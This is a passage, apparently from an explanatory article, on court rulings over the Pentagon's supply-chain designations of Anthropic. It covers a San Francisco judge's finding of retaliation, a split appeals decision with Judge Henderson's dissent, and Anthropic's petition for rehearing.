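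Courts have disagreed about that step. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under a different law, ruling that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that the supply-chain law covers restrictions imposed with good intentions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated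 a national security threat".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
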